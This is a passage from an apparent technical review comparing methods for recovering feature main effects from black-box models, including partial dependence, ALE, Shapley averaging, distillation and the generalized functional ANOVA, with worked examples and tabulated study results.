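In the example, x₂ is 1 in 80% of the cases with x₁ = 1, so the average prediction for those cases is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. For x₁ = 0 it is 0.4. Subtracting the mean of 3.6 gives a curve that is −3.2 at x₁ = 0 and +3.2 at x₁ = 1, which is 60% taller than the partial dependence curve.

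The excess comes from the other coin, x₂. When x₁ is 1, x₂ is usually 1 too, so its effect of ±2 averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The conditional plot adds this 1.2 to the effect of 2 from x₁. The curve for x₂ includes the same kind of excess, so adding the two curves counts the shared part twice. When both coins are 1, the sum predicts 3.6 + 3.2 + 3.2 = 10, but the model predicts 8.

The same thing happens when the model has no interactions. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, take f = x₁ + x₂, where x₂ equals x₁ plus independent noise of the same variance. The conditional curve for x₁ is 2x₁, twice the true effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A regression on x₁ alone also picks up the effects of other variables correlated with x₁.

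The plot correctly shows what the model predicts on average for people with a given value. It is the right plot for an insurer who wants the average predicted claim of 20-year-old drivers, but it shouldn't be read as the contribution of age.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The method measures small changes in the prediction near real rows and adds them up:

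1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row, predict twice, once with the feature moved to the upper end of its interval and once with it moved to the lower end. Leave the other features unchanged.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, and centre the resulting curve.

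If the model has a derivative, the curve is the running total of its average slope, with the average taken over rows that really have the value z:

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the bottom of the range up to x. Taking differences within a row removes the bias of the conditional plot. For f = x₁ + x₂², moving x₁ from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the prediction by exactly 0.1, and the x₂² cancels because the row's x₂ stays the same. In the 50 repetitions with the neural network, the ALE curves were always close to the true line and parabola.

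An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve requires 2n predictions, where n is the number of observations, regardless of the number of intervals. Partial dependence with 50 grid points requires 25 times as many. On the census data, each ALE curve took about nine seconds, even with 500 intervals, compared with nine minutes for partial dependence. The two methods produced nearly identical curves, so correlated features do not always distort partial dependence.

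The choice of intervals can change the ALE curve. If one interval covers both values of a coin, every row enters the average, and the local effect of x₁ is (2 + 6)/2 = 4, which gives a curve of ±2. With a boundary at 0, the rows with x₁ = 0 have their own interval, and only the rows with x₁ = 1 determine the step from 0 to 1. Of these, 80% have x₂ = 1, so the step is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 and the curve is ±2.6. The choice matters less when there are many distinct values and plenty of rows. ALE always requires ordered values, however, and categories such as occupation have no order.

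An ALE curve for age also adds up effects measured on different people. The step from 20 to 21 is measured on young people and the step from 60 to 61 on old people, so if age interacts with other features, the total rise between 20 and 61 may not apply to anyone.

### Shapley values averaged by feature value

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between one row's prediction and the average prediction among the row's features. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages over every order in which they could be revealed. With v(S) as the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, feature j receives

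φⱼ = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)!/p! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of other features. With two features there are only two orders, so the first feature receives ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)].

In most software, v(S) is a partial dependence, which fixes the features in S and averages over the others as if they were unrelated to those in S. When both coins are 1, v is 3.6 for the empty set, 5 for either coin alone, and 8 for both together. The first coin's share is then ½(5 − 3.6) + ½(8 − 5) = 2.2. When x₁ is 1 but x₂ is 0, its share is only 1.2.

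A Shapley value therefore depends on the whole row, so a plot of it against x₁ is a cloud of points instead of a curve. Averaging the points at each value of the feature produces a curve, a method Tan and colleagues call gSHAP. For x₁ = 1 the average is 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 2, and for x₁ = 0 it is −2.

This averaging makes sense because, with independent features, a Shapley value is the sum of the feature's main effect, half of each pairwise interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. For a fixed value of the feature, the interactions average to zero, leaving the main effect. With dependent features, the interactions no longer cancel under the usual definition of v(S), and the result also depends on which definition is used. If v(S) is the average over only the rows that share the known values, the curve in the example becomes ±2.24.

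Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for every set of features, or about a million sets per row with 20 features, and each v(S) is an average over many rows. Kernel SHAP approximates the values for any model by sampling, and TreeSHAP computes them quickly for decision trees by using the trees' structure. When Ferrere and colleagues compared several recovery methods, they limited Kernel SHAP to averages over 50 or 200 background rows. The partial-dependence version also has the problem of unrealistic rows. Most values of a continuous feature occur only once in the data, so Asashiba and colleagues advise smoothing the cloud of points, which makes the curve depend on the choice of smoother.

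### Distillation into an additive student

Distillation treats the black box as a teacher. One replaces the true outcomes in the data by the teacher's predictions and trains an additive model, the student, to reproduce them. The student's shape functions are the recovered effects. Tan and colleagues choose them to minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ [F(xᵢ) − h₀ − h₁(xᵢ₁) − … − hₚ(xᵢₚ)]²

where F is the teacher and each h is one of the student's curves. They used two kinds of student, one made of cubic splines and one of bagged boosted trees from the InterpretML package. The second can include pairwise terms. The cost is one teacher prediction per row plus the training of one additive model.

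With the matching coins, the best student has a constant of 3.6 and a curve of ±2 for each feature. It predicts −0.4 when both coins are 0, 3.6 when they differ and 7.6 when both are 1. These predictions are off by 0.4 in the common cases, where the coins match, and by 1.6 in the rare ones, where they differ. Squared error counts every row equally, so the student matches the teacher most closely where most of the data lie, and the teacher's predictions on impossible rows do not affect the curves.

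The student is trained to minimize its distance from the teacher, so it should be more faithful than other additive explanations, and Tan and colleagues found that it generally was. But the curves also depend on the type of student. Tree students produced more jagged curves than partial dependence did for the same network.

Correlated features also make the recovered curves harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 degrees in a bicycle-rental dataset. They left the "feeling temperature" column unchanged, although its correlation with temperature is 0.988. After they retrained the network and distilled it again, the student's curves for both features had a bump. They conclude that one cannot interpret the curves of correlated features separately. The experiment does not establish whether the bump in feeling temperature came from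 the network or from distillation, since the network saw both columns and may itself have used feeling temperature to predict the extra rentals.

### The functional ANOVA for dependent features

One can move any function of x₁ from a main effect into a pairwise term without changing the total. A decomposition therefore needs constraints to make its terms unique, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* explains. All terms of the functional ANOVA are uncorrelated when the features are independent, but this requirement is too strict when they are dependent. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are correlated, the main effects of f = x₁ + x₂ should be correlated too.

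The generalized functional ANOVA relaxes the requirement. Charles Stone developed the principle in 1994, and Hooker formulated it in 2007 as a least-squares problem. Among all sets of functions g, one for each subset S of the features, find those that minimize

E[(f(X) − Σ g_S(X_S))²]

subject to the condition that

E[f_S(X_S) · g_T(X_T)] = 0

for every smaller set T contained in S and every function g_T of the features in T. Here f_S is the solution for subset S, and X_S are the features in it. This condition is hierarchical orthogonality. It requires a pairwise term for age and income to be uncorrelated with every function of age alone and every function of income alone. Equivalently, the term must average zero among people of any given age, and among people with any given income. But the main effects of age and income may be correlated with each other.

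The full set of terms can reproduce f exactly, with zero squared error, so the constraint determines the terms. Hooker proved that the solution is unique if the joint density of the features is bounded and stays above some positive number over the whole range, which means that every combination of values is possible.

For the matching coins, the solution has a constant of 3.6, main effects of ±2, and an interaction of +0.4 when the coins match and −1.6 when they differ. If x₁ is 1, the interaction averages 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, as the constraint requires. The variances of the main effects (4 each) and the interaction (0.64) add up to 8.64, which no longer equals the variance of the predictions, 13.44. The remaining 4.8 is twice the covariance between the main effects and cannot be attributed to either feature alone.

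A conditional average gives each main effect directly when the features are independent, but when they are dependent, the average at a given x₁ also includes the expected main effect of x₂. That extra term is the 1.2 that inflated the conditional plot. Dependent features therefore require solving for all the terms together, which is why the decomposition was hard to use in practice for so long.

The generalized decomposition returns the right curves for f = x₁ + x₂. The centred functions x₁ and x₂, with no interaction, satisfy the constraint and add up to f apart from a constant, so by the uniqueness result they must be the solution. Iwasawa and Matsumori state that the decomposition, like the conditional plot, can fail in this example, but their criticism applies to versions that force the main effects to be uncorrelated.

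With two features, the main effects are also the best additive fit, so a perfectly flexible student would learn them. With three or more features, the two can differ. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and let the model be f = x₁x₂. A third feature, x₃, equals x₁x₂ in 90% of cases and has the opposite sign in the rest. The model never uses x₃, and the generalized functional ANOVA attributes the whole function to the interaction between x₁ and x₂. An additive student can't represent that interaction, so it uses x₃ as a substitute. It learns the curve 0.8x₃, which explains 64% of the model's variance. High fidelity therefore doesn't prove that a student's curves describe what the model uses.

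Most of the methods gave ±2 for the matching coins, but this agreement is due to the symmetry of the example. Apley discusses a less convenient case, f = x₁x₂ with standard normal features that have a correlation of ρ. Each method's curve for x₁ is then a multiple of x₁² − 1:

| Method | Matching coins | Multiple of x₁² − 1 when f = x₁x₂ | Multiple for ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | ±2 | 0 | 0 |
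| Conditional plot | ±3.2 | ρ | 0.80 |
| Accumulated local effects | ±2 or ±2.6 | ρ/2 | 0.40 |
| Averaged Shapley values (partial-dependence version) | ±2 | ρ/2 | 0.40 |
| Additive distillation and generalized functional ANOVA | ±2 | ρ/(1 + ρ²) | 0.49 |

The average slope at z is ρz, which accumulates to an ALE curve of ρz²/2, although Apley's text gives a multiple of ρ. Partial dependence is flat because the effect of x₁ is positive for half the values of x₂ and negative for the other half, so the two cancel. The other methods give a parabola because x₂ tends to be positive in the data when x₁ is. Apley doubts that main effects mean much in such a case and advises against interpreting them without the interaction.

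### Estimating the decomposition for any model

Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit set of building blocks for the generalized functional ANOVA, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary regression. The blocks are polynomials divided by the density of the data. For one feature, a block has the form φₘ(xⱼ)/pⱼ(xⱼ), where pⱼ is the feature's density and φₘ is the Legendre polynomial of degree m. Legendre polynomials are standard polynomials on the range from −1 to 1, and those of degree 1 or higher integrate to zero over that range. For a pair of features, the block is φₘ(xⱼ)φₙ(xₖ)/pⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ), where pⱼₖ is their joint density.

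Dividing by the joint density makes the blocks satisfy the constraint automatically. The average of a pair's block times any function of xⱼ is the integral of their product weighted by the joint density. The density cancels, leaving the integral of φₙ over xₖ as a factor, which is zero. Every pairwise block is therefore uncorrelated with every function of either feature alone, however dependent the two features are.

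The same construction works for the coins, with signs in place of polynomials and probabilities in place of densities. The block for one coin is ±1/0.5, or ±2. The block for the pair is 1/0.4 = 2.5 when the coins match and −1/0.1 = −10 when they differ. The model equals 3.6 plus the two single-coin blocks plus 0.16 times the pair's block. The last term is the interaction found above, 0.16 × 2.5 = 0.4 when the coins match and 0.16 × (−10) = −1.6 when they differ.

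For real data, the procedure is as follows:

1. Rescale the features. Standardize each one to mean 0 and variance 1, then apply the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that squeezes all numbers into the range from −1 to 1. Only the explanation uses the rescaled features, and one can plot the finished curves on the original scale.
2. Estimate the density of every feature and every pair as a sum of Legendre polynomials, usually up to degree 4 to 6. Each coefficient is an average over the data. Such an estimate can come out negative, so replace anything below a small floor, typically 0.01, by the floor.
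3. Build the blocks, with polynomials up to degree 10 at most, and evaluate them for every row.
4. Keep only blocks for single features and pairs, and leave out all higher-order interactions. If there are too many pairs, leave those out as well.
5. Regress the model's outputs on the blocks. A selection procedure first picks the useful ones, and ordinary least squares then gives their coefficients.
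6. Add up the weighted blocks for each feature to get its main effect, and centre it.

The method queries the black box only once for each row of real data and requires no knowledge of its internal structure. Decomposing a boosted tree model of house prices in 20,640 California districts took 11 seconds on a laptop with pairs. Decomposing a neural network on the same data took 0.13 seconds without pairs.

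The difference comes from the number of blocks. Eight features with polynomials up to degree 10 need 80 blocks for the main effects and 2,800 for the pairs. With the 81 features of the superconductor data, the pairs would need 324,000 blocks, so Ferrere and colleagues used main effects alone there, as they did for the census data. Leaving out the pairs loses the interactions and also turns the regression into a distillation into an additive polynomial student. A feature can then again receive credit for an interaction between others, as x₃ did in the example.

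Errors in the estimated densities also weaken the guarantee, because the cancellation is exact only for the true density. Ferrere and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is good enough and check this by measuring the correlation between each sizeable interaction and the main effects of its features. These correlations were below 0.1 on every real dataset (0 is ideal). They have no theory yet for how far the estimated curves may be from the true ones. The theorem also assumes that features are continuous and that every combination of their values is possible. Strongly correlated data, like the narrow strip in Apley's experiment, nearly violate the second assumption, and the density floor affects the result most in such data.

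### Trees, surrogate networks and grids

*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates the same decomposition for tree ensembles. An algorithm from 2020 required a known distribution of the features, but TreeHFD needs only a sample. It uses the fact that a tree's prediction is constant between its cut points. Suppose a tree cuts age at 30 and 50 and income at 40,000, which gives three age groups and two income groups. The main effect of age then consists of three numbers, the main effect of income consists of two, and their interaction consists of six. TreeHFD finds the numbers that reproduce the tree's predictions while making the interaction average zero within each age group and each income group. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes this step as one quadratic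 problem per tree. Adding the results over all trees gives the curves for the ensemble.

The running time is linear in the number of rows, and the estimates converge as the data grow. Hierarchical orthogonality holds exactly for each tree but only approximately for the sum, because different trees have different grids. The approximation is good if the density of the data varies little within a grid cell. Bénard also found that the curves implied by TreeSHAP are closely related to this decomposition but are noisier and can mix main effects with interactions.

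In *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models into explainable predictor effects*, Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid (2024) replace the black box with a surrogate built like a neural additive model, with networks for single features and for interactions. After training, they adjust the terms so that the main effects capture as much of the model's behaviour as possible and the interactions contain only what remains. This condition, which they call stacked orthogonality, gives the main effects priority over all interactions together, as additive distillation does.

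In Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, which Asashiba and colleagues implement in the R package midr, the user first chooses the highest order of terms to include, usually main effects alone or main effects and pairs. The method then finds the terms that minimize the share of the model's variance left unexplained. Each pairwise term must average zero at every value of either feature, which is another way of stating hierarchical orthogonality. If the model has no interactions beyond pairs, the second-order version therefore targets the same decomposition as the generalized functional ANOVA.

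The software represents each curve by its values on a grid and solves one large least-squares problem. The running time rises steeply with the number of features when pairs of features are included. For 10,000 rows, one standard algorithm took 0.3 seconds with two features and 50 seconds with 16. A faster algorithm cut the 50 seconds to 18, but it cannot detect when the data do not determine a unique solution.

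Such cases arise when features are perfectly dependent. If the coins always match, the two curves must rise by 8 in total, but any split between them fits the data equally well. Maximum Interpretation Decomposition chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared effects, which gives each coin ±2. This rule makes the answer unique, but the equal split comes from the rule and doesn't show how the model uses each coin. When Asashiba and colleagues repeated Apley's experiment with the narrow strip of data, their curves closely followed those of ALE and the true effects in all 50 repetitions.

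A decomposition with so many free values can overfit the black box's predictions, just as a model can overfit noisy outcomes. Asashiba and colleagues used 2,000 rows to decompose a neural network with ten features into ten main effects and 45 pairwise effects. The unexplained share of the variance was 0.12% on those rows and 0.53% on 2,000 new ones. Both shares are small, but the first understates the error on new rows by a factor of more than four, so one should measure the fidelity of any fitted decomposition on rows not used to fit it.

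## How closely do the native and the recovered effects match?

How closely the effects match depends on which curves researchers compare. They can decompose an additive model and check whether the recovered curves match its native ones. This tests only the recovery method, because there is only one model. They can also fit an additive model and a black box to data from a known formula, so they can tell which model is wrong when the two disagree. Or they can train the two models separately on real data, where nobody knows the true curves. This last comparison is closest to the choice a bank or a hospital faces.

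### Decomposing a model whose curves are already known

In theory, the match should be perfect, because partial dependence recovers the shape of an additive model's curves exactly, and so do Shapley values based on it. Any mismatch must come from how a program estimates or centres the curves, or from a method that measures a different quantity.

Ferrere and colleagues trained EBMs, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on six datasets. They trained NAMs on only three of these because the other three would have required too much computation. They then treated every model as a black box and applied their polynomial decomposition to it. The table gives the R² between each model's predictions and the sum of the recovered terms. An asterisk marks decompositions into main effects alone; the others also included pairwise terms.

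| Dataset | NAM | EBM | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | – | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| California house prices | 0.94* | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88* |
| Census income | – | 0.90* | 0.91* | 0.94* |
| Electrical grid | 1.00* | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | 1.00* | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Superconductors | – | 0.88* | 0.86* | 0.89* |

A NAM has no interactions, so the 6% of variance missing on the California data is the decomposer's error. The decomposer's curves are polynomials of degree 10 or less divided by a smooth density estimate, and they can't follow every sharp bend. On the electrical grid data, polynomials of degree 4 were enough for an R² of 1.00, so the NAM's curves there must be very smooth.

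The same reasoning applies to the EBMs, which had ten pairwise terms each and nothing of higher order. A decomposition that included pairs could in principle reconstruct them perfectly, so the 11% shortfall on the California data is also estimation error. Polynomials fit the steps in EBM curves poorly.

The R² depends on how smooth a model is as well as on how additive it is. On the California data, the boosted trees scored only 0.03 less than the EBM, which the method could in principle have reproduced perfectly. Much of the trees' unexplained 14% may therefore also be due to estimation error rather than higher-order interactions. On the census data, the neural network scored higher than the EBM.

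Ferrere and colleagues give three reasons why their R² stays below 1. They leave out interactions among more than two features, their density estimates and regression could be better, and they don't think an explanation should reproduce the last few percent, which they regard as mostly noise. The first reason can't apply to a NAM, and the third is doubtful for one. Some bends in a NAM's curves may well be noise from the training data, but they affect its predictions, so an explanation that smooths them away is less faithful to the model.

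The R² was also computed on the whole dataset, including the rows used to fit the decomposition. This hardly matters for the main-effects fit to the California data, which has only 80 building blocks for 20,640 rows. For the diabetes data, the second-order decomposition started from 740 candidate blocks, with data on only 768 patients. A selection step removed many of the blocks, but the scores of 0.97 and 0.99 could still be too high.

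The sum of the recovered curves can have a high R² even if some of the curves are wrong. If the features are independent, the mean squared errors of the recovered curves add up to the unexplained variance. With an R² of 0.94, the recovered curve for a feature that accounts for 3% of the variance could be flat. If the features are correlated, errors in two curves can also cancel in the sum. Ferrere and colleagues plotted native and recovered curves together, for EBMs on four datasets and for NAMs on two, but compared them by eye and reported no distance between them.

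Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, trained spline-based additive models and additive neural networks, both with some interaction terms, on three tabular datasets: Boston house prices, criminal reoffending and home-equity loans. For each row, they measured the distance between the model's own contributions and those from several explainers. If the model had a term for two features together, they compared that term's contribution with the sum of the explainer's contributions for both features. Their main measure was cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of contributions are proportional, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exactly opposite.

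Kernel SHAP was almost perfect, with an average distance of 0.003 or less for every model. Partial dependence had distances from 0.28 to 0.82. LIME, which fits a straight-line model around each case, had distances from 0.06 to 0.95. MAPLE also fits local linear models but uses a tree ensemble to choose the relevant rows, and its distances ranged from 0.27 to 0.96.

The poor result for partial dependence seems to contradict the theory, but constants probably explain much of it. Carmichael and Scheirer corrected the SHAP contributions for differences in centring, but describe no such correction for partial dependence. A raw partial dependence curve includes the average contribution of all the other features. The four-house EBM from the worked boosting example shows how much this can matter:

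| House | Native effects (rooms, garden) | Raw partial dependence (rooms, garden) | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5, −2.5 | 12.5, 12.5 | 2.00 |
| B | −0.5, −2.5 | 14.5, 12.5 | 1.79 |
| C | −0.5, +2.5 | 14.5, 17.5 | 0.37 |
| D | +3.5, +2.5 | 18.5, 17.5 | 0.01 |

The average distance is 1.04, but subtracting 15 from each raw curve would make the match perfect. Carmichael and Scheirer noticed that some recovered curves had the right shape but were too high or too low. Interaction terms also add to the error, because the partial dependence curves of two features leave out the interaction between them, while their Shapley values include it.

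They were surprised that SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for dependent features, did worse than Kernel SHAP, with distances of 0.11 and 0.21 on the Boston models. But SHAPR estimates a different quantity because it averages over rows that share the known values. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂, both features are centred, and each feature's expected value given the other is 0.6 times the other, then the Shapley value it estimates for x₁ is 1.3x₁ − 0.3x₂, while the native effect of x₁ is x₁.

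For a few features, Carmichael and Scheirer also measured the distance between the curves, as a share of the interquartile range of the true contributions. One column in the Boston data was derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town. For a network trained on this data, the error for that column was 13% with Kernel SHAP, 168% with SHAPR, 304% with LIME and 359% with MAPLE. An analyst checking the network for racial bias could have missed the effect with three of the four explainers.

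Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang got much worse results for Kernel SHAP in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*. For 50 test cases from each of ten datasets, they ranked the features by the size of their contributions and compared the explainer's ranking with the model's own. Their score, a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top places, ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Kernel SHAP scored between −0.01 and 0.77 on spline-based additive models and between 0.48 and 0.87 on EBMs.

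Interactions can't explain this, because on all nine datasets where both models trained successfully, Kernel SHAP did worse on the spline models, which had no interactions, than on the EBMs, which had ten pairs each. Centring might explain it. For house B, the garden's contribution of −2.5 outranks the rooms' −0.5. Raising the rooms curve by 5 and lowering the constant by 5 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the rooms then contribute +4.5 and rank first. InterpretML centres the curves of an EBM, and SHAP contributions are centred too, but Sun and colleagues describe no centring of the spline curves. If they left those curves uncentred, the rankings could differ even where every curve had the right shape. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP may also have contributed.

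### Fitting both kinds of model to a known function

Ferrere and colleagues constructed a function of three features for which they could calculate the true main effects. These simplify to

f₁ = 5x₁³ − 5x₁ and f₂ = 3x₂² + 2x₂ − 1

The function also has a wavy interaction between x₁ and x₂. The third feature has no effect but is correlated with the other two, so a method could wrongly attribute an effect to it. They drew 10,000 rows, trained a NAM, an EBM and a boosted tree ensemble on them, and recovered the ensemble's curves with TreeSHAP and TreeHFD. They also applied Kernel SHAP to the function itself.

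All the curves for x₁ and x₂ closely followed the true ones, and those for x₃ stayed near zero. This was again a comparison by eye, and the test was fairly easy because the correlation between any two features was only 0.17 and the interaction accounted for about 7% of the function's variance. A second version, which started from normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5, gave similar results.

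Tan and colleagues found a clearer difference with a function that has no interactions at all:

F₁ = 3x₁ + x₂³ − π^x₃ + exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2 + |x₅|) + x₆ log|x₆| + √(2|x₇|) + max(0, x₇) + x₈⁴ + 2cos(πx₈)

They added two irrelevant features, drew all ten independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and simulated 50,000 rows. They trained an additive tree model directly on these data, along with a large neural network (two layers of 512 units) and a small one (one layer of 8 units). They then recovered each network's curves by distillation and by partial dependence. The table gives the root mean squared error against the true outcomes.

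| Model | Error of the model | Error of its distilled curves | Error of its partial dependence curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.02 | – | – |
| Large network | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Small network | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The curves from the large network have six times the error of the additive model's native curves. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks, which combine all their features in every layer and cannot easily represent a plain sum. The distilled student could have learned the right curves, because the same kind of additive model reached an error of 0.02 when it trained on the true outcomes. It learned worse ones because the network's predictions were worse. Partial dependence, which trains no student, gave the same errors, and the recovered curves changed when the network changed.

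Roughly three quarters of the large network's squared error was in its main effects, and one quarter came from interactions it wrongly learned. With independent features, the squared error is the sum of the error in the main effects and the variance of these spurious interactions. The network's total squared error is 0.14² = 0.0196, and that of its distilled curves is 0.12² = 0.0144. The distilled curves were slightly more accurate than the network because distillation removed the interactions.

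These errors are all small compared with the function's variance of about 5.7, and the large network explains 99.7% of that variance. But the distilled curves for x₄ and x₆, the two that Tan and colleagues plotted, missed some of the more complex parts of the true shapes. Each of these features accounts for less than 2% of the variance, so a network can get details of their curves wrong and still predict very well.

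This test favours the additive model, because the true function is additive. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, tested native curves on data with a strong interaction. They were mainly interested in their own model, NAMformer, which combines a small network for each feature with a transformer, the type of network used in language models:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + G(x₁, …, xₚ)

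The transformer part, G, can represent any interaction, but it could also absorb the main effects and leave the curves meaningless. To prevent this, NAMformer trains with feature dropout, as a NAM does, and the dropout can also switch off G.

The simulated outcomes were a sum of known curves s₁(x₁) + … + sₚ(xₚ), plus the product of all the features and some noise. Thielmann and colleagues calculated the R² between each learned curve and the corresponding s and averaged over the features. The NAMformer in this table encodes its numerical features in a piecewise linear form:

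| Features | Spline-based additive model | EBM | NAM | NAMformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

An EBM with pairwise terms had the same scores as the EBM without them, as expected if the software fits the main effects first and then freezes them. Each model learned some features' curves much better than others, which the averages don't show. With nine features, the standard deviation of the R² was 0.74 for the EBM and 0.56 for this NAMformer.

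The EBM's low scores may not all reflect errors. The spline model and the EBM work very differently but have almost the same scores, which suggests that they learned similar curves and differ from s for a shared reason. The reason could be that s is a term in the formula and not necessarily a main effect. If the features don't average to zero, part of their product belongs to the main effects, as with the product of two coins in the worked example on functional ANOVA. A model that learned those main effects correctly would then get a lower score.

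Thielmann and colleagues also offer a proof that feature dropout makes the curves identifiable. But the identified curve is the one a conditional plot estimates, which also picks up the effects of correlated features. The proof also relies on training steps in which only one term remains active. They switched off each term with a probability of 0.1, so if terms drop out independently, a given feature is the only active term in about one step in 1,100 with three features and one in a billion with nine. The proof can therefore hardly explain why NAMformer did so well in the simulation. The simulation compares native curves with the truth and includes no curves recovered from a separate black box.

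### Separately trained models on real data

To compare native curves with those of a separate black box, one would train both models on the same rows, express their predictions on the same scale, and centre both sets of curves over the same data. For each feature j, a natural measure is then

Dⱼ = √(average of [native effectⱼ − recovered effectⱼ]²)

with the average taken over the rows. One would also need the distance between two EBMs trained on different samples of the data. Without that baseline, there is no way to tell whether a gap is due to the type of model or to chance.

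Neither Ferrere and colleagues nor Thielmann and colleagues report such a distance for real data. Ferrere and colleagues compare each additive model only with its own decomposition. Thielmann and colleagues plot the latitude and longitude curves of 25 NAMformers trained on the California data, but don't show another model's curves alongside them.

*An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (Mahya and Fürnkranz, 2023) comes closer to the question, though it compares predictions instead of curves. It tests whether an interpretable model trained without a black box's outputs can match those outputs as well as an explainer that uses them. For six yes-or-no prediction tasks, Mahya and Fürnkranz trained a GA2M directly on the data and used MAPLE to explain the black box. They scored how well each separated the cases that the black box labelled yes from those it labelled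 no, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The GA2M scored from 0.76 to 0.99 and MAPLE from 0.73 to 0.96. They write that the GA2M scored higher on every dataset, but in their results table MAPLE is ahead on the bank marketing data, by 0.825 to 0.807.

Two models that both predict the same outcomes well must agree to some extent, so this result is less surprising than it may seem. It is also weak evidence about the curves. To make the two methods comparable, Mahya and Fürnkranz reduced each feature to a single importance weight and multiplied it by the feature's value. A GA2M curve for age that rises and then falls then becomes a straight line. Even some of the weights disagreed. In the census data, marital status was one of the important features for the GA2M but had little weight in MAPLE.

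Ferrere and colleagues also report importance scores, which give some indirect evidence. They measured a feature's importance by the average absolute height of its recovered main effect, as a percentage of the total for all features. In their boosted trees for California house prices, median income accounted for 33% of the importance, latitude for 18% and longitude for 18%. In the neural network, the figures were 22%, 31% and 27%, although the two models predicted about equally well (R² of 0.84 and 0.81). The decomposition of the trees included pairs and that of the network did not, which may explain part of the difference. On the bicycle data, where both decompositions included pairs, the two models were much closer. The hour of the day accounted for 50% in the trees and 51% in the network, and the temperature for 20% and 23%. The agreement between separately trained models thus seems to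 vary a lot between datasets, and two black boxes can differ as much as one might expect an EBM to differ from a black box.

### Why similar rankings are weaker evidence than similar curves

Ferrere and colleagues also compared their main effects with Shapley values from the same trained model. They ranked the features by importance under each method and calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. The average over five datasets was 0.91 for TreeSHAP and 0.93 for both Kernel SHAP and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks. They caution that the methods could still explain individual predictions differently, and that both could be wrong. The results also don't show how an EBM compares with a separate black box, because each pair of rankings came from the same model.

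Two methods that produce identical curves will also rank the features' importance identically, but the rankings can match even when the curves differ. Importance depends only on a curve's average absolute height, so turning every curve upside down would leave the ranking unchanged.

Rankings also don't show how large the differences are. For the neural network on the California data, median income accounted for 22% of the importance measured by main effects but only 11% of that measured by DeepSHAP. It came third in both rankings, and only two minor features swapped places, so the correlation was still 0.98.

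The lowest correlation, 0.76, was between the main effects and TreeSHAP on the bicycle data. For two rankings of p features without ties, Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 Σ d² / (p(p² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. One of the eight features had 1.5% of the importance by main effects, which put it seventh, but 9.9% by TreeSHAP, which put it third. Four other features each moved down one place as a result. The sum of the squared differences is therefore 16 + 4 = 20, and the correlation is 1 − 120/504 = 0.76. Judging by the order in which the paper lists the features, this one is the day of the week. That would make sense, since people rent bicycles at different hours on working days and at weekends, and Shapley values, unlike main effects, include a share of such interactions.

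A high correlation can arise even when the detailed order is random. Every method sorted the twelve features of the electrical grid data into the same three groups of four, with the highest importance, slightly lower importance and almost none. If two methods agreed on these groups but ordered the features within them at random, their correlation would still average 128/143, or 0.90. The main effects had correlations of 0.89 with Kernel SHAP and 0.90 with DeepSHAP on these data. These correlations therefore show agreement about the groups but not about the order within them, and an analyst would have to compare the curves to find out whether the methods agree on how any single feature affects the prediction.

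## Why can equally accurate models and methods show different main effects?

Two analysts can train models on the same data, reach the same accuracy and plot different curves for the same feature. Sometimes their models make identical predictions, but the analysts have divided those predictions among the terms differently. In other cases the models are different functions that predict about equally well on the available data.

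### The same predictions from different terms

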